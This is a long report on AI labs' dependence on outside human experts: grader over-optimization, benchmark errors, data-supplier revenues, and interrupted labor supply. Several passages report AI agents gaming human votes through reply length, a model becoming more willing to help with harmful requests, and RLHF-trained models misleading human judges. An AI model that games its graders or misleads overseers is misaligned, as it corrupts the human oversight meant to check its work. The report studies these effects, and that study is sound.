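Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimized a chatbot's replies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and later fell. When the chatbot simply chose the highest-scoring of many replies, the large model's score followed this curve:

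quality = d(a − bd)

In this formula, d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from what the chatbot would usually write, a is the initial benefit of optimization, and b reflects the damage from the grader's errors. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, quality rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls to zero at d = 10. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The experiment was a simulation, so it can show how over-optimization works but not how soon it would occur with physicians as the judges.

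In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in which ten AI agents each trained a copy of the same pretrained model for up to six days. Visitors to a conference and a website then asked the ten models questions and voted for the better of two anonymous replies, casting 1,291 valid votes. In a second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its model and had three more days to improve it. Visitors then cast another 1,319 valid votes on the new versions.

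Eight of the ten models moved closer to a version trained by NVIDIA, which made the pretrained model. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most. Its model had often given very short replies, and the median length of its replies rose from 61 to 508 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Adjusted for length and formatting, the model's expected share of votes in a comparison with NVIDIA's version rose from 23% to 45%.

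Some of the agents learned to please voters in less useful ways. The longer reply had won 72% of the decisive votes in the first stage, and one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. Another agent used a reward model that predicted votes about as well as length alone did. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash became more popular but much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on one test rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

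Human ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with benchmark scores in the first stage but only 0.30 in the second. Their correlation with WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge rates chat replies, was higher, at 0.95 and then 0.79. Correlations would fall like this if optimizing for votes had made other measures less reliable, but with ten models a correlation below about 0.65 could be due to chance. The agents also had more time and computing power in the second stage, so Huang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the change came from the votes.

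The votes in *RSI Arena* came from visitors rather than contracted experts. A lab could collect similar votes from its users during a walkout, but would learn little from them about whether medical advice was correct.

### Human times and faulty tests

Many claims about the speed of AI progress also depend on work by people outside the labs. METR, for example, needs skilled people to measure how long its tasks take. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's testers could give up on a task, mostly had to stop after eight hours, and counted toward the average only if they succeeded. If four people would need 4, 6, 10 and 16 hours but had to stop after eight, the recorded average would be 5 hours instead of 9.

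Few of METR's longest tasks have measured human times, and METR has to estimate the rest. Measuring them would be expensive, because having three people do a task that takes a month of full-time work would use about 500 hours, and METR needs many tasks to locate a model's limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that finding the task length a model completes 99% of the time would require many more very short tasks, for which reliable human times are harder to get.

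Language models can estimate how long some tasks would take people. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used one model's estimates and found that the length of task AI can complete doubled about every five months between 2023 and 2026. METR, using measured times, had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. If the estimating model always guessed twice the true time, the task lengths would be wrong but the doubling rate would still be right. If its guesses became less accurate as tasks got longer, the rate would be wrong too, and detecting this would require timing people on some of the long tasks.

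*BRIDGE* (2026) instead predicts how long tasks take humans from how well models perform on them. For GDPval's tasks, an AI judge decided whether the models had succeeded, without seeing an expert's version. The researchers call this judge "at best a proxy" for expert preferences. Replacing measured human times with predictions can make the result depend more heavily on another human measurement.

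People also need to check benchmarks for mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. METR had found wrongly rejected code in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen problems where faulty tests were most likely. The benchmark could therefore fail correct code on some problems and pass code that maintainers would reject on others.

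OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains how such errors arise in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's tests come from real software projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so a different solution can be correct and still fail. Mathematics benchmarks have had similar errors, even though their questions have clear answers. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of them.

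Some of these errors remained for a long time even though experts had reviewed the problems, so human review does not guarantee that a benchmark is free of errors. OpenAI says that flaws have recently become easier to find as models have improved, so AI might reduce the work of auditing. But a lab still needs a way to decide which answer is right when its best model's answer differs from the answer key.

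### Spot checks or a steady supply

The evidence supports two expectations about how much human judgment a lab will need. One is that labs may need experts only for occasional checks if automatic graders keep improving. These graders already come close to individual experts in several fields. In nearly all the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal drives the improvement and people only check the outcome.

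Checking a grader in each occupation takes many more expert judgments than checking it overall. To estimate a grader's overall agreement with experts to within three percentage points, a lab would need about 900 expert judgments, assuming agreement of around 70%. If each took an hour, as in GDPval, 23 people could finish in a week. But a grader that works well on average might grade nursing or tax law poorly. Estimating agreement equally precisely for each of GDPval's 44 occupations would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person. Accepting a margin of ten points for each occupation would reduce this to about 3,600 hours.

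Checks of an AI grader against human judgments would probably go out of date quickly because of over-optimization. Each new model has learned to score well on the old grader and may exploit mistakes in it that the previous model did not. A lab that released a model every month instead of every six months would need six times as many checks a year. The human judgments would also be more valuable, because they would be among the few signals the lab had not already trained against.

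These two expectations are compatible if the lab needs fewer judgments per model but trains new models much more often. The larger effect depends on how quickly a grader loses accuracy under training, which the published tests do not establish. The agents in *RSI Arena* received only one round of human feedback. A useful experiment would train several generations of a model against the same grader, have experts judge each generation, and compare the results with those from a grader given fresh expert labels for each generation.

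During a walkout, the lab could have its own staff check work in the areas they know best. AI researchers can judge AI research, as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The lab would have more trouble with medicine, law and other fields in which it employs few experts. It could keep training models in those fields, but with less and less idea of whether they were improving.

### Judging work better than one's own

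Fresh judgments are only useful if experts can still recognize work better than their own, and there is some evidence on this from medicine. According to The Decoder, doctors could improve answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, although answers the doctors wrote alone scored lowest. By April 2025, the newest models scored higher than the doctors. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 beats doctors even when they have unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

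In HealthBench, the models outscored physicians on criteria that physicians had written, so the physicians who wrote them could evidently describe a better answer than most of them would write in practice. Still, a rubric gives points only for what its writers thought of. A model would get no credit for pointing out an unknown drug interaction, and Hisada and colleagues cite earlier findings that rubrics can miss unexpected errors.

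Training can also make a model's mistakes harder to see. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by giving people only a few minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After the model had trained on human feedback, it was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. Experts with more time might do better, but they would cost more.

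AI can help people judge expert work. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a model that wrote critiques of code found more bugs than paid reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the model found about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

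Assistance may also make people too willing to agree with the machine. In the business study, annotators who saw the automatic grades rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, even though their own independent grades often differed by more than ten points. They may have thought both grades were reasonable, or deferred to the one they were shown. A lab that used experts only to approve a model's verdicts could not tell which had happened unless it had some of the experts grade the work before seeing the verdicts.

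Researchers could measure the benefit of debates and critiques because they already had correct answers or could confirm the bugs. They have no answer key for work beyond every available expert. A lab could test its AI-assisted judges on problems people have already solved and hope the judges do equally well on harder ones, or it could wait to see whether the advice, code or research works.

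## What labs buy from outside experts and what they pay

If AI could already do the experts' writing and judging, labs should be buying less of both as their models improve. Purchases are useful evidence because labs spend their own money and can see their own unpublished results. But labs disclose very little about this spending, so most figures come from suppliers, investors and journalists.

### The price of a task

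Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one RL task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. The simulated software can be expensive too. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a program as complex as Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so if a lab used the Slack copy for 300 tasks, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

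Experts' pay is consistent with these prices. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, reports that spending ten hours or more on a single rubric is not unusual. Contrary Research puts average pay at Mercor, a supplier that recruits professionals for the largest labs, at $85 an hour in October 2025, and Mercor's markup at about 35%. At those rates, a ten-hour rubric would cost a lab about $1,150. People in the industry told The Verge that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for each training run.

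At $1,000 each, 100,000 tasks would cost $100 million. Mechanize, the environment vendor, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing power to train on each task, which would add $240 million. The tasks would then make up 29% of the total cost. At $200 each they would make up 8%, and at $2,000 about 45%.

Cheap tasks can therefore be a poor bargain. Paying $1,000 per task instead of $200 adds $80 million. If the better tasks reduced the share of faulty ones from 40% to 5%, the lab would waste $84 million less on computing power, enough to cover the added cost. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so it benefits commercially from a high estimate of the computing cost.

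Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The premium may only compensate the supplier for sales it gives up, but labs that pay it are still spending money to have something their competitors lack. A walkout that affected every lab equally would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

The largest reported budget is Anthropic's. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. These figures are for different companies, and Anthropic had only discussed its figure, but Barber and Denain conclude that compute spending will remain far larger than spending on environments. As the two-input example showed, an input can still be hard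 for a lab to replace even if it accounts for a small share of spending.

Interviewees described quality control, rather than a shortage of experts, as the main limit on production. One founder said finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer lab worried about contractors using chatbots to do the work, leaving the lab paying expert rates for data it could have generated itself. A lab that lost its contractors might therefore find replacements well before it could get reliable work from them.

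Suppliers' revenue excludes the environments that labs build themselves, and xAI and Anthropic have advertised jobs building them. That revenue could therefore fall because labs were hiring experts directly rather than because they needed fewer.

### What suppliers bill and what they keep

Suppliers usually report everything their customers pay as revenue, including the money that goes to contractors. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes this practice at Mercor, whose annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million that September. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Mercor says Surge AI and Scale AI count revenue the same way (Zeff, *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*).

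The best recent figures come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor billed $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. About 91% of the 2026 amount came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop.

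In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, 茄子 (2026) adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. That would have left it about $200 million for those six months, before staff and office costs.

Snorkel AI sells finished datasets and environments instead of charging for experts' time, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Micro1 sells some datasets to several customers, and Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports a gross margin of 80 to 90% on these. The table gives the latest figures for each supplier, with annualized revenue marked as "a year".

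| Supplier | Total billings | Date | Kept after paying contractors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year | June 2026 | about a third | 茄子, citing The Information |
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion a year | 2026 | – | The Information |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year | about August 2026 | $150–200 million a year | Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million a year | September 2026 | – | Reuters |
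| Scale AI | $2 billion (expected) | 2025 | – | *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | – | Contrary Research |
| Turing | about $300 million a year | early 2025 | – | Contrary Research |

The rows cover different dates, so adding them up would not give the size of the market. Some of the growth rates are also doubtful. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had a run rate of $150 million in November 2025 according to *Feeding the machine*, but $550 million in January 2026 according to The Information. Either its sales more than tripled in two months or the two figures measure different things.

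Still, the recent figures all indicate rapid growth. Snorkel's annual run rate rose from about $20 million to more than $350 million. Mercor grew partly by gaining customers who left Scale after Meta bought a stake in Scale, but Scale told The Verge that its data business had also grown every month since that deal. Meanwhile, by Anthropic's count, Claude was leading a growing share of the company's AI research. Automating more research evidently has not yet led the industry to buy less from outside experts.

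### How much of the money pays for people

Suppliers' headcounts make the workforce look larger than it is. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* by its chief executive, Foody (2026), which announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. But Mercor says only about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine.

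Most of those 30,000 probably work part-time. Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. At $85 an hour, $4 million buys about 47,000 hours of work, or around an hour and a half for each contractor. That would be enough for about 5,900 people working eight-hour days. By the same calculation, the $1.5 million a day Mercor paid in October 2025 was enough for about 2,200 people.

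An increasing share of the money pays for AI. Foody says that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, not counting contractors' pay. At Snorkel, experts design the tasks and rubrics while AI does much of the checking. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that for the foreseeable future all useful data for labs will have some human input and require automation.

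Mercor also expects people to account for less of its costs. Its gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030, according to 茄子. If the 2030 forecast is right, contractors will receive at most 44 cents of each dollar customers pay that year, down from at most 73 cents in 2025. Forecasts for investors tend to be optimistic, but this one suggests that a supplier's sales could keep growing quickly while the hours people work grow much more slowly.

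### Whether human data costs more than compute

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has argued that labs already spend more on human data than on computing power. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the main data suppliers' total estimated revenue in 2024 with the cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The data cost about 3.1 times as much.

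The comparison counts only the final training run of each model, and leaves out the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that a lab pays for beforehand. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. If the other developers divided their spending the same way, human data would have cost about 0.3 times as much as all research compute. Final runs took larger shares at two Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, but even MiniMax's share would still lower the ratio to 0.7.

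The revenue figures are also flawed because they include sales to customers who did not train any of the models in the comparison, and Scale's include government contracts. But they leave out what labs spend on their own data teams, so correcting them would not necessarily make human data look cheaper.

Zhu and Kang also calculate that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, though they acknowledge that the figure mostly reflects Mercor, which had barely started in 2023. That growth rate is implausible for the whole industry. Surge and Scale alone billed about $2.1 billion in 2024, so the industry would have earned only roughly $25 million in 2023, yet investors had valued Scale at $7.3 billion in 2021.

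The same argument appears in two case studies of individual models. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 examples and about $500,000 of computing power. If people had made the examples at $100 each, they would have cost $14 million. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, 600 examples at that price would have cost about $60,000, compared with $360 for the computing. In both cases, the data would cost more than the computing even at $10 per example. But these prices are assumptions, and neither calculation shows what the developer paid. MiniMax also spent $141 million on research compute in about a year, about ten times the hypothetical $14 million.

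The claim is more plausible for adding one skill to a lab's existing model, because the lab doesn't have to pay for the earlier research again. Even then, whether it holds depends on how the lab trains the model. Mechanize estimates that computing power costs $2,400 per task, which is more than the price of all but the most expensive tasks.

*Feeding the machine* cites estimates from investors and industry insiders that labs spent over $10 billion in total on data in 2025. OpenAI's research compute alone cost roughly $9.5 billion that year, judging by Barber and Denain's statement that the $19 billion projected for 2026 was about double the 2025 figure. The data estimate may be too high. Even if Surge had doubled its 2024 revenue, Surge, Scale, Mercor and Turing together would have billed only about $5 billion in 2025. Smaller suppliers, licensed data or labs' in-house work would have to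 account for the rest.

### From cheap labels to expert criteria

Early suppliers needed many workers more than they needed skilled ones. Before language models, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could earn pennies for labeling pictures of cats and dogs, and workers for Scale drew boxes around stop signs for self-driving cars. After ChatGPT, suppliers needed people who could judge a chatbot's replies. Surge's platform paid around $30 an hour for this work, compared with Mercor's later average of $85.

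Labs wanted more expertise partly because ratings had limits. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding intelligent but were not reliable enough to be very useful. Labs therefore paid professionals to write rubrics for work that a computer could not check, such as financial analysis or advertising copy. Labs also wanted more realistic programming tasks. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, and Mercor soon started selling to labs directly.

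Credentials do not guarantee high pay. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes the top of the market, but Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* reports that a contractor with a doctorate told the journalist Karen Hao that Mercor had offered her $55 an hour. The average of $85 is therefore a poor guide to what any particular lab pays for a skill.

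The change badly hurt at least one older supplier, the Australian company Appen. It was worth the equivalent of $4.3 billion in August 2020 and had lost 97% of that value by December 2025. Appen had earned 80% of its revenue from five technology companies, so losing even one of them was a serious risk. Its decline shows how quickly labs can stop buying from a supplier. Other suppliers were growing rapidly at the same time, so it isn't evidence that labs stopped needing people.

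### A moving frontier or one field after another

Sales to labs could be rising for either of two reasons. Experts may remain useful in every field because each improvement in the models makes harder work worth teaching, and labs would then depend on experts for as long as models keep improving. Or labs may buy what they need from one field, stop, and move on to the next, which would leave them with fewer and fewer fields to buy from.

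Josh Dzieza, who wrote the feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, expects something like the second. Longreads quotes him predicting that a given job will last only until machines can imitate it, and that people will eventually run out of skills to sell because expertise takes years to develop.

Total spending could rise for years even if he is right, so a rising total would not show whether the work was running out. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Suppose labs spend $10 million on each one and never return to it. If they cover 40 occupations in the first year and double the number every year, annual spending rises from $400 million to $3.2 billion by the fourth year. That leaves only 200 occupations, so spending falls to $2 billion in the fifth year and stops in the sixth.

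Spending within one field would be better evidence, and software is the best field to examine because labs started there early and models are unusually good at it. Demand for software work has continued. *Feeding the machine* ranks software engineering as the field in greatest demand in late 2025, and coding was still one of Snorkel's biggest areas in September 2026. But the tasks have changed. A founder told Barber and Denain that environments were moving from fixing a bug so that tests pass to working in a programmer's full setup, with project-tracking software and a code editor.

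By contrast, one interviewee thought that demand for mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't carry over well to other abilities. This could mean that labs have bought most of what they need, or that they prefer to spend the money on skills that bring in more revenue. Programming suggests that a lab can exhaust one kind of task and still need others in the same field.

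Labs also still buy the older kinds of data. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, says new forms of training add to demand for the old ones instead of replacing them. He sells both, so he has an interest in this view, but suppliers' revenue growth fits it better than the idea that each new method makes the previous work obsolete.

Contractors' experiences are harder to interpret. A former content marketer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya lost work to ChatGPT and then joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people were writing questions, ideal answers and criteria. Managers paused the project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later. The woman with the doctorate lost her project after two weeks. Both accounts show that the work is insecure, but neither contractor learned whether the model had mastered the subject. The projects could also have ended because the client had enough data, changed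 its plans or moved the work to another supplier.

In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, another contractor described a project where the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and workers lost pay if they took longer. The workforce tripled over the same period, so an individual can earn less on a project even while the lab is buying more work.

A more basic disagreement is about how much training in one field helps in others. Kang told The Verge that if labs were right about general AI, their need for human data would fall as performance rose, but they were spending more on increasingly specialized datasets. Foody similarly says that reinforcement learning has "a limited generalization radius", so labs have to build tests for everything they want to improve. Their arguments explain the growth in sales well, but labs would also buy more if training carried over widely, because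 each task would then improve a model in several fields and be worth more to them.

Mercor expects foundation-model labs to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to 茄子, as it sells more to startups and large companies. The labs' 91% share was worth about $1.8 billion a year at Mercor's June 2026 run rate. If total revenue grew beyond $5.5 billion, labs could spend the same amount and still account for less than a third.

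### What labs disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed using data labor in their system cards, the documents that labs publish with new models. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic listed data-labeling services and paid contractors among its sources of training data. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentioned information from human trainers. Neither company gave the number of hours, the professions involved or the cost, so readers cannot tell from these disclosures whether one model needed more data labor than the last.

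Kang suspects that labs talk less about data than about data centers because large purchases of expert work make their claims about general AI less convincing to investors. But ordinary secrecy would be enough to explain this, since competitors could use a list of the experts a lab hires to work out what it plans to teach its models next.

Stock market listings may produce better records. Denain and Wu could estimate research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai only because both companies published their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu expect similar opportunities if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Those documents would show spending on human data only if they separated payments to data suppliers from other research costs. Zhu and Kang recommend that organizations tracking AI development start recording these payments as well.

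### What a price leaves out

Even complete records of what labs pay would not show how much they would lose if they could no longer buy the work. Suppose two labs each pay $1,000 for a physician's rubric. The first could get an equally good rubric from its own model for $1,100, including the cost of checking it, so it would be $100 worse off without the physician. The second has no substitute and would lose $50,000 in business if the skill went untrained. After saving the $1,000 fee, it would be $49,000 worse off.

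The price may not reflect this difference, because competition between suppliers tends to keep it close to the cost of recruiting and paying the physician. Growth in purchases may not reflect it either. The first lab might buy more rubrics every year because people are still slightly cheaper than its model, while the second might do so because it has no other way to train its models.

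## Cases in which the supply of data labor was interrupted

Some labs have lost part of their supply of data labor, and these losses test their dependence on it more directly than the price they pay. If the work was hard to replace, losing it should have forced the lab to pay much more for a substitute, accept worse data or release a model late. The best-documented cases are Google and OpenAI leaving one large supplier in 2025, and Meta suspending its work with another in 2026.

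### Google and OpenAI leave Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Several of Scale's other customers competed with Meta. They had given Scale proprietary data and prototype products for its contractors to work on, and they worried that Meta would learn their research plans, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

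Google was the largest of these customers. It had paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. After the Meta deal, it tried to move all its key contracts elsewhere. If Google had planned to spend evenly over the year, it needed other suppliers for roughly $100 million of work. Reuters reports that a single annotation could cost as much as $100, so this was probably at least a million annotations.

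Google was talking to several of Scale's rivals within days, and two people familiar with the contracts said the move could happen quickly. The chief executive of Handshake said demand had "tripled overnight", and the chief executive of Labelbox, another rival, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both had an incentive to report high demand, but Mercor's growth suggests that the industry could handle a shift of this size. Mercor's annualized revenue rose by at least $350 million between March and September 2025, equivalent to at least $175 million over half a year. Much of that increase may have come from other customers, but it shows that a single supplier could add more work in six months than Google needed to move.

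Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, a summary for investors, says that customers changed suppliers quickly because switching costs were low, and that several suppliers shared the work. Google had already been spreading its purchases among more suppliers for over a year, though not in anticipation of this event.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI had been winding down the relationship before the Meta deal (Metz, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had decided that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, and it was increasingly using newer suppliers such as Mercor. Its departure was therefore mostly a change of suppliers at its own pace.

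Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported a delay to any model, but both were writing within days of the deal, too early to see one. A CNBC report from November, reposted as Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), mentions no delay either. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, but it had started leaving Scale months earlier, so the release date is weak evidence about the effects of a sudden loss. Google declined to comment on the split, and none of these reports shows how long its move took or whether the replacement data was as good.

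The effect on contractors was much easier to see. Several found few or no projects on their dashboards after Meta's rivals paused work with Scale AI, according to VnExpress' *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*. In July, Scale laid off 200 employees and stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025). Briefly's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* describes workers complaining about lower pay and leaving the platform.

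Scale nevertheless says in *Scale's Next Era* (2026) that its data business did better in the second half of 2025 than in the first. It gives no revenue figure for that business, so outsiders can't check this or tell whether Meta made up for the lost customers. If the claim is true, the market was growing fast enough for Scale to recover while its former customers bought from its rivals.

### Meta suspends its work with Mercor

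Mercor's interruption began with a security breach. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that the versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but that Mercor was among the thousands of organizations affected. Mercor told its staff about the attack on March 31 and publicly confirmed the breach soon afterward, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

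The breach may have exposed the training methods of several competing labs, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all Mercor customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely while investigating. OpenAI also investigated but continued its current projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports an investigation at Anthropic too.

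When Meta paused its work with Mercor after a data breach, contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours. One of these projects, Chordus, taught models to check their answers against several internet sources. LLMBase's *Meta pauses Mercor partnership after data breach exposes AI training secrets*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED, says Mercor tried to move these contractors to other work. If they accepted, Meta's pause would have made more experts available to its competitors.

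Meta apparently thought that a pause of unknown length would harm it less than another leak. It also had an unusually good alternative to Mercor in Scale, of which it owned 49%. OpenAI's decision to continue is harder to explain. It may have relied more heavily on Mercor or thought that its projects were safe.

Mercor was paying contractors more than $2 million a day around the time of the breach and more than $4 million a day by August, so labs as a group evidently didn't stop buying from it for long, if they stopped at all. But these totals don't show whether Meta returned, how much work it missed, or whether it finished a model late, and the April reports were published too early to answer those questions.

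### Losing workers in one country

Meta also ended a contract with Sama, a San Francisco company that employed data workers in Nairobi. Swedish newspapers had reported that workers labeling footage from Meta's smart glasses had to watch private moments in users' lives. Meta paused the work in March 2026 and then ended the contract, saying that Sama did not meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek article based on Guardian reporting.

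In April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers, most of them on the Meta contract (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, 2026). Sama said at the time that it would continue data annotation and model evaluation. Seven months later, it was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). LiFO does not mention a replacement for the workers or a delay to any Meta product.

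In 2024, Scale's platform Remotasks stopped offering work in Kenya but continued in other countries. No lab publicly attributed a model's delay to the exit. Scale could choose which country to leave, and much of the work in Kenya, such as labeling images, didn't depend on local knowledge.

Workers would be harder to replace if a task required knowledge of their country's language, laws or medical practice. Hisada and colleagues, for example, adapted a rubric to Japanese medical practice. If Japanese physicians stopped working for labs, physicians in Kenya or the United States could not easily do that work.

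Regulators could also interrupt the supply from one country. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Outlier, a Scale platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that noyb asked for fines and that Scale called the claims unfounded. A fine would only make the work more expensive, but an order to stop monitoring workers or handling their data might halt it.

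### Losing one kind of worker

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, cut its own workforce. On September 12, 2025, it told at least 500 generalist annotators by email that it was dismissing them. They made up about a third of its 1,500-person annotation team, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*, and the company promised to pay them until their contracts ended on November 30, as described in Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*.

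The annotators xAI laid off were on its payroll, but they did much the same work as outside contractors. xAI had also reportedly paused its work with Scale that summer, so it was reducing two sources of generalist labor within a few months. At the same time, it planned to increase its team of specialist tutors in science, finance, medicine and coding "10X", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*.

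This fits OpenAI's explanation for leaving Scale. Both companies thought they needed fewer generalists but still needed people. But xAI may not have carried out its plan. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company stopped hiring specialist tutors less than a year later. If that is right, xAI may have had enough specialists, run into other problems or found a substitute.

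GlobalLogic, which supplied Google with people to rate its AI's answers, also dismissed some of its raters in 2025. Like the dismissals at xAI, these suggest that the company could manage with fewer raters, but not that it could manage without any.

### When Meta's own staff objected

Most of these interruptions began with a decision by a customer or an employer. One exception was in June 2026, when Meta paused a program that collected data from its employees to train AI. The employees had objected, largely over privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026).

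Recordings of employees' work differ from rubrics that people agree to write for a fee. A programmer might refuse to let her employer record her work but willingly spend an afternoon writing tests. Still, a lab that lost its contractors would probably ask more of its staff, and Meta's experience shows that staff may refuse some requests.

### Why one supplier is easier to replace than a profession

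The cases differ in what the lab lost and in how much anyone has reported about the replacement.

| What the lab or supplier lost | Case | Who ended or paused the work | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | Google and Scale, 2025 | Google | Talks with rival suppliers within days |
| One supplier | OpenAI and Scale, 2025 | OpenAI | Mercor and others, over several months |
| One supplier | Meta and Mercor, 2026 | Meta | Not reported |
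| One supplier's workers in Kenya | Meta and Sama, 2026 | Meta | Not reported |
| One country's workers | Remotasks in Kenya, 2024 | Scale | Workers in other countries |
| Some generalist annotators | xAI, 2025 | xAI | Planned to hire specialists |
| Some raters | GlobalLogic, 2025 | GlobalLogic | Not reported |
| Data from a lab's own staff | Meta, 2026 | Meta, after staff objected | Not reported |

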